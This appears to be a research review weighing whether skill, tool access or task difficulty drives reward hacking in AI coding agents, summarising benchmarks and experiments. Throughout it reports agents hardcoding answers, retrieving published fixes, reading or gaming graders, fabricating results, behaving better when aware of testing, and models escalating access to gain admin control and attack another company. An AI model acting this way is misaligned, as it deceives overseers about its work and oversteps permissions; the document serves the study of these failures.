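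The decline in cheating among Anthropic's models is real, but it covers only a handful of models and starts from one that cheated unusually often. Each release also differed from the last in both training and skill, and Anthropic has a reason to train against reward hacking because it reports the rates when it releases models. If skill alone reduced cheating, other developers' models should also have cheated less as they became more skilled.

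### Incomplete work or cheating

SpecBench's programs are much larger than EvilGenie's, but its gap may not measure cheating at all. Since almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, *s*ᵥₐₗ was close to 1 throughout, and the gap was roughly

Δ ≈ 1 − *s*ₜₑₛₜ.

The gap was close to the share of held-out tests that the program failed, so saying that stronger models had smaller gaps is nearly the same as saying that they wrote better programs. Much of the trend appears because MMLU and the held-out tests both measure skill.

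When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. The most common failure, which they don't regard as deliberate cheating, was to build each feature separately. In one database, the code for grouping data couldn't find columns that the code for joining tables had produced. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Weaker models produced more programs with this flaw and fewer sound ones.

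A gap can also arise when nobody takes a shortcut. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 had written it under human supervision for a different project, which had its own large set of tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. The original project's tests contained only valid programs, so nobody had noticed the missing checks.

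Incentives still explain part of the gap. In another experiment, the researchers added visible tests that combined several features. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could already make the features work together but had no reward for doing so. The agent resembled Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher, who neglects whatever the exam leaves out. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, probably because the combinations were too hard for the agents.

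SpecBench is therefore good evidence for part of the optimistic view. Skill reduces the amount of work that an agent leaves undone when the tests don't check it. Deliberate exploits were too rare in SpecBench to show whether skill also makes an agent less willing to copy an answer.

### Skill or trained reluctance

EvilGenie's results suggest that agents avoided cheating for some reason other than how little work it would save. Codex failed to solve 33 of the 145 ordinary problems honestly. Cheating would have saved it the most work on those problems, and it could open the file that contained the answers. Yet it hardcoded answers on only one, used a heuristic on another and submitted an honest but wrong solution to the other 31. Skill can't explain why it rarely cheated on problems it couldn't solve. Training that discouraged cheating is a more likely explanation.

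The deterrent seems to have been weaker on the nine ambiguous problems, where Codex solved two honestly and hardcoded answers on four. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to hardcode an answer when their own answer is also correct. The program then needs only a small change to pass the test, and the change may not seem dishonest. So the large saving in effort led Codex to cheat often only when it also had a plausible excuse.

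The contrast between models is sharper in Gui's study. The agents had to plan repairs to the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler collection LLVM, all large open-source projects. Gui ran each model three times on each of 20 tasks. The projects' developers had already published every repair, so an agent could try to cheat by looking for it instead of working it out. Gui blocked all network access, let the agents read files but not change them, and removed later versions from each project's history. The study therefore measured attempts to cheat, since none could succeed.

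Nearly all of the eight open-weight models, which their developers publish for others to run, made such attempts. They tried to download the published fix, searched the project's stored history for deleted versions, and looked through the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code. No model made such an attempt when the task was to correct an email address in a copyright notice or to add a label to an image format. More models tended to make them on harder tasks. Gui measured difficulty by how much a model's reward varied between tries at the same task. This measure identifies tasks that models sometimes solve, but it would miss any that they always fail.

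Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, and its only flagged action was inspecting the installed software packages during a task about a build failure. Gui considers this ordinary engineering for any model, and concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the cheating users reported in earlier ones. The coding company Cursor reached the opposite conclusion about the same model in a more open environment, as the next section describes.

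Opus 4.8's record fits the optimistic view if the model found these tasks easy. But Gui doesn't report how often each model solved them and deliberately doesn't rank the models, so the study can't show whether skill or training explains the record. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, two Claude models never cheated on tasks that no agent could pass honestly, which favours training as the explanation.

Comparisons within model families give mixed results. Leaving out the build failure, nine of Gui's tasks came from FFmpeg and LLVM. Kimi K2.7 Code attempted exploits on none of these nine, and the newer Kimi K3 on three. GLM-5.3 attempted exploits on three, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a lighter version, on five. If the newer and heavier models are more skilled, skill went with more attempts in the Kimi family and fewer in the GLM family. The counts are also somewhat broad, because Gui's list of suspicious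 actions includes listing the system's software libraries, which an engineer might do for honest reasons.

One GLM-5.3-Flash run is hard to reconcile with the claim that capable agents don't bother to cheat. Asked to fix a fault in a video decoder, the model indicated in its reasoning that it remembered a published repair, and it immediately tried to download it. When that failed, it checked whether the connection was down and looked for later versions in the project's files. It then worked out a repair by analysing the code. The agent could produce a repair without the published one, but trying the download first took only one command. An exploit can be worth trying even if it would save little work, provided that trying it takes almost no effort and there is little to deter the agent.

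### Longer searches and larger tasks

An agent that falls short at first might do the job properly with more time. Zhao and colleagues tested this by placing each coding tool inside a program that repeatedly prompted it to improve its work. One program, AIDE, explores several branches and builds on the version with the best visible score. Another, Linear, improves a single version step by step, and a third, Autoresearch, does the same but keeps the best version so far. None of them reliably closed the gap. With Codex, AIDE gave the best held-out test results and Autoresearch gave the largest gap. With OpenCode, AIDE gave the largest gap. The worst gaps often grew as the search went on.

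The C compiler task shows how a longer search can replace honest work with an exploit. At one point Codex had written a genuine but unfinished 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later it used an existing compiler to work out the correct output for each visible test and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, little more than a third the length of its own compiler. AIDE selected this version for its higher visible score of 97%, although it passed none of the held-out tests. An agent capable of finishing the compiler might have had less use for the table, but AIDE's selection method would still not have favored the honest version if both had the same visible score.

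Skill helps even less when a score has no upper limit. An agent has nothing left to gain once it passes every test, but it can always raise its score by making a program faster. In an earlier study included with *SpecBench*, the same researchers asked agents to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. The public score was the speed of each program running alone, and the private score was the speed of training a whole AI model with that program inside it. The share of cases where only the public score improved rose from 26.4% after ten steps to 57.8% after a hundred. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps use up most of the honest improvements, leaving mainly exploits for later. Some of the cases where only the public score improved may be harmless, however, since a genuinely faster component doesn't always speed up the whole system.

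That study found no consistent ranking of models either. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of such cases on the graphics programs, at 84.0%, and GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest, at 70.5%. On ten algorithm design problems, Claude had a lower rate than GPT, at 33.3% compared with 55.7%.

Larger tasks also counteract the gains from skill. In SpecBench, the worst-case gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. It was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size is a rough measure of difficulty, and it explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs.

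Gabor and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the decline in cheating among Anthropic's models. EvilGenie's problems stayed the same while the models improved, so the problems were easier for the later models. Those models might have cheated as much as their predecessors if the problems had been equally hard for them. A later section covers tests that vary task difficulty, which can check this directly.

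OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how much harder tasks can become before the added difficulty cancels the gain from skill. Suppose a researcher gave agents two-to-four-hour tasks in March and four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. The success rate would have risen from 23% to 35%, and the average number of attempts per success would have fallen from 4.3 to 2.9. But attempts at longer tasks probably take more effort. If they took twice as much, each success would have taken about 30% more effort in October than in March. Honest work would have taken less effort per success only if an attempt at the longer task took less than about 1.5 times as much effort as an attempt at the shorter one. Copying a leaked answer would have taken about the same effort in both months.

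## The case that wider access makes exploits cheaper faster

An agent can copy a leaked answer only if its tools and permissions let it reach the answer. The pessimistic view of wider access is that an agent usually has some honest way of doing its task already, so another tool makes honest work only somewhat easier. The same tool may let the agent carry out, in a few calls, an exploit that was impossible before.

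Suppose an agent that repairs bugs gains access to the web. It can now read documentation, which cuts an honest repair from 20 tool calls to 15, and it can also download the published repair for the same bug in 2 calls. Honest work takes 25% fewer calls, but the agent, which needed no deterrent before, will now cheat unless the deterrent is equivalent to at least 13 calls.

The argument is weaker for an agent's first tools. In the log task, for example, the command line made both honest work and cheating possible at once. The argument applies best to agents that can already do their work and then gain further access.

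### Finer control in a traffic simulation

Some of the earliest systematic evidence predates language-model agents. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained RL agents in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and blood glucose control, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on a proxy reward, then measured the true reward, meaning what the designer wanted.

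In the traffic simulation, the agent set the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. Pan and colleagues rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a set step. They made the step smaller to give the agent finer control, and kept the model the same size. As control became finer, the proxy score stayed roughly level while the true reward fell.

The extra precision therefore changed how the agent reached its score without raising the score. RL reinforces two routes equally if they earn the same score, so nothing in training favoured the route that was better for the designer. The experiment didn't measure how much effort either route took. It shows only that a wider choice of actions can move an agent towards worse behaviour.

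The clearest traffic exploit appeared in larger models. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller models let a self-driving car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger models stopped the car on the slip road. The cars on the highway greatly outnumbered it and no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose even though the stopped car's passengers were stuck. The change in behaviour was sudden, which would make it hard to predict from tests of smaller models.

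Better information had a similar but weaker effect. In the epidemic simulation, the agent decided how strict social distancing should be, and more testing gave it a more accurate picture of infections. Its proxy score stayed about the same, but its true reward fell slightly. The proxy left out the political damage from restrictions, so the agent was neglecting an unmeasured goal rather than exploiting the proxy.

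In Riverraid, by contrast, larger models did better on both the proxy and the true reward. The agent flew a plane along a river. The proxy rewarded it for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger models flew more skilfully, so they survived longer and earned points for passing checkpoints. Even here, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on, which kept it alive without any flying.

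In Pan and colleagues' four simulations, greater ability lowered the true reward under five of the nine proxies. It did no harm where the easiest ways to raise the proxy also served the designer's goal. The agents learned from scratch and weren't trained to avoid cheating, so nothing deterred them from it. Language models may behave differently because developers often train them against cheating.

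### Why more tools are harder to check

A language-model agent may have dozens of tools and can feed one tool's output into another. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that the work of checking such an agent grows faster than the work of giving it tools. They quote a former leader of the Qwen model team, who warned that better tools make a model more useful but also give it more ways to chase a score.

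They begin by counting the qualities that matter in the agent's work. Each tool adds at least one, which is whether the agent used it correctly. Pairs of tools add more, because the agent may pass data from one to the other wrongly or use them in the wrong order. *T* tools form *T*(*T* − 1)/2 pairs. If a fraction *α* of these pairs interact in a way that matters, the number of qualities is

*N*(*T*) ≥ *T* + *αT*(*T* − 1)/2,

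which grows roughly with the square of *T*. Wang and Huang call this assumption the combinatorial interaction axiom.

The second step is that an evaluation budget of *C*(*T*) for *T* tools covers at most *C*(*T*)/*c* qualities, because checking each one uses at least some fixed amount *c*. Adding a 21st tool takes about as much engineering as adding the second, since each needs a connector and a description, but checking it fully means testing it with each of the other 20. Wang and Huang therefore expect evaluation budgets to grow more slowly than *T*². If so, coverage, the share of qualities checked, tends to zero as the number of tools increases.

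For example, suppose that every pair of tools interacts and that the evaluator can run two checks per tool. Five tools have 5 + 10 = 15 qualities, one for each tool and one for each pair, and ten checks cover 67% of them. Twenty tools have 20 + 190 = 210 qualities, and 40 checks cover only 19%. Coverage falls because quadrupling the number of tools quadruples the checks but multiplies the qualities by 14.

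The result depends heavily on *α*, which Wang and Huang don't estimate. If only one pair in ten interacts, five tools have 6 qualities and twenty have 39, so two checks per tool are enough to cover them all. Coverage stays at 100% until the 22nd tool is added, though it still tends to zero as the number of tools grows. It's also unclear what should count as one tool. A command line counts as one here, although an agent can use it to run thousands of different programs.

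The third step is that lower coverage makes reward hacking more severe. In the model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among all the qualities. A parameter *λ*, between 0 and 1, represents how far the agent pursues the score instead of what the designer wants. If a quality has importance *w* to the designer and weight *r* in the score, the agent gives it a weight of

- *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w* if the evaluation checks it
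- (1 − *λ*)*w* if the evaluation doesn't.

Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into unchecked qualities, usually puts in less, and produces a worse overall result than the designer's ideal. They conclude that the severity of hacking grows without bound as agents gain tools.

That last conclusion doesn't follow, because the proof shows that some distortion exists, but not that it gets worse as coverage falls. The table below continues the example of two checks per tool. It assumes that all qualities matter equally, that the score weights each checked quality by its true importance (*r* = *w* = 1), and that each quality improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. The last two columns give the value lost compared with the best use of the same effort.

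| Tools | Qualities | Coverage | Value lost if *λ* is 0.5 | Value lost if *λ* is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 67% | 4% | 18% |
| 20 | 210 | 19% | 5% | 56% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 4% | 2% | 80% |

When *λ* is 0.5, the loss rises slightly and then falls. With 100 tools, the evaluation covers so few qualities that it draws little effort away from the others, and the agent's concern for the designer's goals guides most of its work. When *λ* is 1, the limiting case, the agent cares only about the score and puts no effort into anything unchecked, so the loss keeps growing, as Wang and Huang predict. In this model, the danger of extra tools therefore depends on how much the agent cares about its score relative to the designer's goals.

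An evaluator might try to avoid the counting problem by having one judge score the whole result. Wang and Huang reply that a single score covers only one of the *N* dimensions. But if that score gave every quality its true importance, the agent would have no reason to neglect any of them. The held-out tests in SpecBench work partly in this way, since one test can require several features to work together. The main difficulty is making the score accurate, and a large number of interactions may well make that harder.

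Even where the argument holds, it concerns neglected qualities, like the thinking skills that Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher leaves out, and not how many calls an exploit takes. A new tool can lower coverage without making an exploit possible, and permission to read the grader's files can make one possible without any interaction between tools. Low coverage affects the choice rule mainly by weakening the deterrent, because an evaluator that checks less of the work is less likely to catch cheating.

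A conjecture in the same paper comes closer to comparing the effort that honest work and cheating take. Honest work has diminishing returns, so an agent with more resources gains less from each additional unit of effort. In the square-root example, nine times the effort triples the quality, but the benefit of one more unit falls to a third of what it was. If the benefit of making the work harder to evaluate stayed the same, a sufficiently capable agent would switch some of its effort to that. Wang and Huang call the range of ability where this leaves the designer worse off a "capability trap", and they say their proof is incomplete.

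The conjecture is nearly the reverse of the optimistic argument because it assumes a score that can always go higher, whereas the optimistic argument assumes one with an upper limit, such as the number of tests passed in a fixed set.

Wang and Huang also predict that the same model will neglect unchecked qualities more when it has more tools. Researchers could test this directly by keeping the model and the tasks the same and changing only the access, but they leave this experiment to future work.

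### Coding scores with and without the web

In June 2026, the coding company Cursor published an experiment with this design, except that it varied what agents could reach rather than how many tools they had. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* used two benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. Both contain real bugs from public software projects whose developers have already published the fixes.

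In the standard environment, agents could use the web and search the project's stored history, either of which might contain the repair. In the sealed environment, Cursor replaced the history with a single snapshot and blocked network access except to registries for installing software packages. The difference between an agent's scores in the two environments measures how much it gained from the web and the history.

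Jain also had an AI auditor read 731 runs on SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. The auditor saw the problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the run passed. It judged that Opus had found the published repair on the web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of runs, and had taken it from the project's history in 9%. Of the successful runs, 63% relied on a retrieved repair.

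Opus often retrieved repairs that it could probably have worked out itself. It passed 87.1% of SWE-bench Pro in the standard environment, so if the audited runs are representative, it passed about 55% of all tasks with a retrieved repair. Sealing the environment reduced its score by only 14.1 points, to 73.0%. Opus could therefore apparently have solved about three-quarters of the tasks with retrieved repairs honestly, or about 41 of the 55 points. This is evidence against the claim that a capable agent won't bother to cheat. Finding the published repair was presumably easier than writing an original one, and the deterrent was too weak to offset that advantage.

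The environment sometimes gave the agent a reason to look for an existing fix. One task used a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, but its machine had a newer version of jq that included the fix. When the bug didn't appear, the agent inferred that someone had fixed it and began to search for the fix. Another agent found a copy of the benchmark online that contained both the hidden tests and the reference fix.

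Jain's results for SWE-bench Multilingual allow a comparison between models by the percentage of tasks each passed at its highest effort setting. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model.

| Model | Sealed environment | Standard environment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.06 | 76.33 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.47 | 84.80 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.03 | 91.16 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.20 | 79.00 | 3.8 |
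| GPT-5.5 | 74.40 | 77.80 | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 71.60 | 79.15 | 7.5 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the sealed score rose by 6.0 points, while the gap rose by almost 9. About 60% of the apparent improvement in the standard environment therefore came from the web and the history. The agents had the same access throughout, so the gap grew because the newer models gained more from it.

The contrast is sharper among the tasks each model failed in the sealed environment. Opus 4.6 failed about 24% of all tasks there, and wider access turned only about one in 90 of those failures into a pass. Opus 4.8 failed 18%, and wider access turned about half of those failures into passes. Between the two models, the average number of honest attempts per success fell by only 7%, from 1.31 to 1.22.

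These figures are weaker evidence for this case than they appear, because they mix ability with willingness. A model that never looks for a published repair has the same small gap as one that looks and fails. Some evidence suggests that Opus 4.6 was willing to look for answers but not very good at finding them. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that the model sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a web-search test, and went looking for the answer key. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times, or nine attempts per success. Blocking web access would not have helped Anthropic, because the honest task was to search the web.

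Jain's results compare one model at different effort settings, which rules out differences in training. When Opus 4.8 went from low to high effort, its sealed score rose from 74.4% to 79.3%, and the gap narrowed from 5.2 points to 3.8. From high to maximum effort, the sealed score rose by only 2.8 points, while the gap widened to 9.1. The first increase in effort mostly improved honest work, while the later one mostly helped the agent benefit from the web and the history. Zhao and colleagues suggested a similar sequence for agents speeding up programs. The pattern isn't consistent across models, since Opus 4.7's gap was slightly smaller at maximum effort than at the setting below.

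Jain notes that the GPT models showed no similar rise. But GPT-5.5's sealed score at the highest setting was slightly lower than GPT-5.4's, so comparing them doesn't reveal much about what happens as a model becomes more skilled. Comparing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.6 is more informative. Their sealed scores were within two points of each other, but GPT-5.5 gained more than ten times as much from the same access. Skill at honest work evidently doesn't determine how much a model benefits from an exploit.

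Some of the gap may not be due to cheating, because sealing off the web also removes legitimate help, such as documentation and discussions of similar bugs. Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing in the sealed environment, which suggests that this help made little difference, at least for that model. A newer model might make better use of it. The audit is stronger evidence that most of Opus 4.8's gap came from retrieved repairs, although it covered only SWE-bench Pro.

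Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a coding model that competes with the others in the table, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's. But Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study, falling from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Pro when Cursor sealed the environment. Jain also found that agents tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping, so the size of the gaps depends partly on the instructions.

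The findings seem to contradict Gui's study, in which Opus 4.8 made no clear attempt to find published repairs. Gui's restrictions can't fully explain this, because other models tried to download repairs despite them. Opus 4.8 may be reluctant to work around a restriction but willing to use access it already has. An engineer would be right to use a published repair for a bug at work, and a model may not recognise that doing the same in a test defeats the test's purpose.

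### When the agent can reach the scoring code

An agent can use web access to find an answer, or read the scoring code to learn how to score well without one. In METR's 2025 study, o3 cheated over 43 times as often on tasks with a visible scoring function, which came from a set of research engineering problems called RE-Bench, as it did on the other tasks.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes one of these problems, on which METR had reported cheating in almost every run. The agent has to speed up a script that further trains a language model, while keeping the resulting weights (the numbers that training adjusts) essentially the same. The scoring code times the script and compares the weights it produces with a reference set, so an agent can skip the training and copy the reference weights.

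This exploit takes little effort, while an honest agent has to find one real improvement after another. The exploit also scores better than honest work, because no script that trains a model can be as fast as one that does no training. An agent that reads the scoring code can easily discover the exploit, because the code shows that the score depends only on the time and the final weights.

If greater difficulty alone made cheating on RE-Bench ten times as common, and the effects of difficulty and visible scoring code multiply, visibility or some other difference would still have to account for a further factor of more than four. METR's comparison can't separate these effects. Separating them would require running the same tasks with the scoring code visible in some runs and hidden in others.

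A year later, hiding the scoring code was less of an obstacle to cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent program. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Unlike o3, which had used scoring code that was open to it, Sol obtained information that the designers had tried to hide.

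An agent can use the intermediate submissions to learn whether its honest work is going well, but Sol used them to learn about the tests. It can therefore be hard to remove an exploit without also removing something useful. A skilled agent may also find exploits in access that would be harmless if a weaker agent had it, so an evaluator can't rely on an earlier judgement about a permission when assessing later models.

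The cheating also made Sol's skill almost impossible to measure. METR gives models a set of tasks and estimates their "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the set as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol's estimate depended on what METR did with the runs in which it cheated:

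| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method is to count the runs as failures, which in effect treats Sol as unable to do those tasks honestly. Cursor's results suggest this can be wrong, since Opus 4.8 apparently retrieved many fixes it could have written itself. Excluding the runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

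Sol's high rate of cheating doesn't show that greater skill leads to more cheating. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. It also says that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its published summary, but METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

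Agents can also widen their own access. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months during training, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI took that control away in early July 2026 and repaired the weaknesses. Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the same system, then reached the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests. Although this took many tool calls, the models had used their skill to turn a narrow permission into a much wider one, so the permissions OpenAI had granted no longer limited what they could do.

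Newer models from the same company have done much better on some tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results that the AI safety firm Gray Swan published in December. Gray Swan gave each model 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Access can't explain the almost eightyfold difference between these two models, because they faced the same scenarios.

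A low rate on a test may not mean a low rate elsewhere. METR warned that if later models showed far less bad behaviour than Sol, they might have learned to avoid detection. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some support to this concern. In an environment designed to tempt models to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, but if the effect is real, Fable 5.2 is more strongly deterred from cheating when it knows that someone is testing its behaviour, and a test it recognises would underestimate how often it cheats with the same access in ordinary use.

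## The case that cheating moves to tasks at the limit of ability

The same model, with the same tools and permissions, may cheat on one task and work honestly on the next. On a third view, the difference is due to difficulty. Harder tasks take more honest work, but copying an answer takes about the same effort on any task. Each model therefore has a level of difficulty above which cheating is easier than honest work, and greater skill raises that level but doesn't remove it.

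The choice rule shows how far skill raises it. Let *d* be the number of tool calls that honest work on a task would take some reference agent, *X* the number of calls an exploit would take the same agent, and *D* the deterrent. An agent *k* times as skilled needs 1/*k* as many calls for either route, so it cheats when *X*/*k* + *D* < *d*/*k*, which is the same as

*d* > *X* + *kD*.

In the log-task example, *X* was 2 and *D* was 4, so the reference agent cheats on any task that would take it more than 6 calls. The limit is 10 for an agent twice as skilled and 18 for one four times as skilled, again assuming that the deterrent doesn't shrink as skill increases.

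This view is consistent with the findings on both skill and access. If tasks stay the same while models improve, more of them fall below the limit and cheating declines. If wider access makes an exploit easier, the limit falls and cheating increases. It also implies that a model that has not cheated on easy tasks will begin to cheat on harder ones, even if its training and access stay the same.

### Standard and hard versions of the same tasks

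The most direct test of this prediction is Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, which includes the log task. It has four task families: training a small model on raw data, investigating service logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from scattered files. Each family has six steps, which an agent can do separately or in a row, with each step using the output of the last. The agent has a command line, a Python interpreter and 15 minutes per task, but no internet access. Its instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring.

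Every step has an honest solution, but an agent can also cheat, for example by skipping a required check, reading the grader's files or altering the code that measures performance. Automatic rules search the record of each run for exploits. Thaman reviewed 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones, and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

Each step also has a hard version, which may involve two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, awkward inputs and more hidden checks. The median successful honest run took 12 calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. According to Thaman, both versions had the same exploits available.

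| Model | Success rate | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
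| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The exploit rate rose in all 13 models. If each model had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of 13 rises would have been about 1 in 8,000. The evidence for any single model is weaker, because each run cost between $5 and $50 and Thaman therefore used only ten instances of each task family per model. Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, but its true rate there could have been as high as 1.3%, above its 1.2% rate on the hard tasks.

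Longer runs could explain much of the increase. An agent that makes 23 calls instead of 12 has nearly twice as many chances to come across an exploit. If the chance of cheating were the same at every call, o3's rate would have risen from 11.8% to about 21%, slightly above its actual rate. The same calculation gives about 13% for o1, also close to the actual figure. But it gives only 1.7% for GPT-4o, whose rate rose from 0.9% to 4.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also started below 1% and rose by about three percentage points. The best evidence that difficulty itself matters therefore comes from models that rarely cheated on the standard tasks.

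The hard versions also contained more decoys. Elsewhere in the paper, Thaman lists decoys and cached answers as material an agent might exploit, so some of the extra cheating may have happened because there were more opportunities to cheat.

Doubling the honest work affected the cheating rate less than changing the model did. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 both completed about 88% of tasks, but Opus cheated less on the hard tasks than o3 did on the standard ones. Even o3 cheated in only a fifth of its hard runs. If a typical exploit took two calls, as in the log task, and honest work took 23, then in its other runs o3 must either have failed to find an exploit or have faced a deterrent equivalent to about 21 calls or more. The two DeepSeek models, which a later section examines, differ even more in their exploit rates despite sharing a base model.

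### Steps that agents can't check themselves

Agents seldom cheated in sequences of one or two steps. The rate rose moderately up to four steps, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the way the tasks are built. In the first four steps, an agent can check its own output, for instance by counting records or confirming that a file has the right format. In every family, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against something the agent can't see, such as new examples for a trained model or new kinds of damage to a dataset.

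An agent that can't test its work doesn't know when to stop or what to fix before submitting. It has to spend effort on faults that may not exist or accept a greater risk of failure, and either choice raises the expected effort per honest success. Inventing a result avoids this problem. In one run on the fourth step of the data family, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and saw that it looked only for three numbers and a model file. The agent made up plausible numbers and supplied an empty file. The submission passed that program, but the grader's own recalculation exposed the fabrication.

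The jump is based on little data. Thaman ran five sequences of each length per model, so the average exploit rate of 8.1% at five steps is about five sequences out of 65. Cheating also increased with length in sequences of much simpler tasks, although the rate at five steps was only 2.3%. So length alone may explain some of the increase.

### Making one route harder at a time

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied the difficulty of honest work and of cheating in separate experiments. They connected text games to a simulated file system, where they planted a file with the solution and, for some games, source code with a deliberate bug. Because they knew where the exploits were, they could automatically detect when an agent used one.

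The researchers tested five models in three games, each with five levels of difficulty for winning honestly. In Wordle, where the player has to guess a five-letter word, they cut the number of guesses allowed from six to two. In the 15-puzzle, they increased the number of random moves used to shuffle the tiles from five to as many as 50. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, they raised the number of disks from three to seven. Cheating increased steadily with difficulty for most models and games.

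In the Tower of Hanoi, the difference in length between the honest solution and the cheat grows quickly as disks are added. The shortest honest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The bug let the agent put larger disks on smaller ones, which reduces the minimum to 2*n* − 1. The agent moves every disk except the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, and then moves the others on top of it.

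| Disks | Shortest honest solution | Shortest solution with the bug | Moves saved by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 31 | 9 | 22 |
| 7 | 127 | 13 | 114 |

A deterrent equivalent to 20 moves would be more than enough with three disks, slightly too weak with five and almost irrelevant with seven. Wordle instead became harder by allowing fewer guesses, which reduces the chance of winning without lengthening the game. In one game with two guesses, a model read the source code before guessing, found the bug and planned to use it.

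Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty of cheating by hiding the Wordle solution at six levels. At the lowest, the prompt gave the file's location. At higher levels, the file was deeper among other folders, and at the highest it was also encrypted, with the key in a separate folder. Three models cheated less as the file became harder to reach. The other two, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, read the solution every time when the prompt gave its location and never at any higher level. They may have taken being given the location as permission to read the file. If not, they didn't cheat at the other levels because they didn't look for the file, and a small hint would have been enough to change that.

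Cheating in these games may not always have been deliberate. The researchers told agents in the prompt that they could use the file system without using up a turn, and usually set no limits on which files they could open. They accept that an agent may sometimes have opened a file out of curiosity. When they explicitly forbade hacks and unintended behaviour, all five models cheated less, but none stopped completely.

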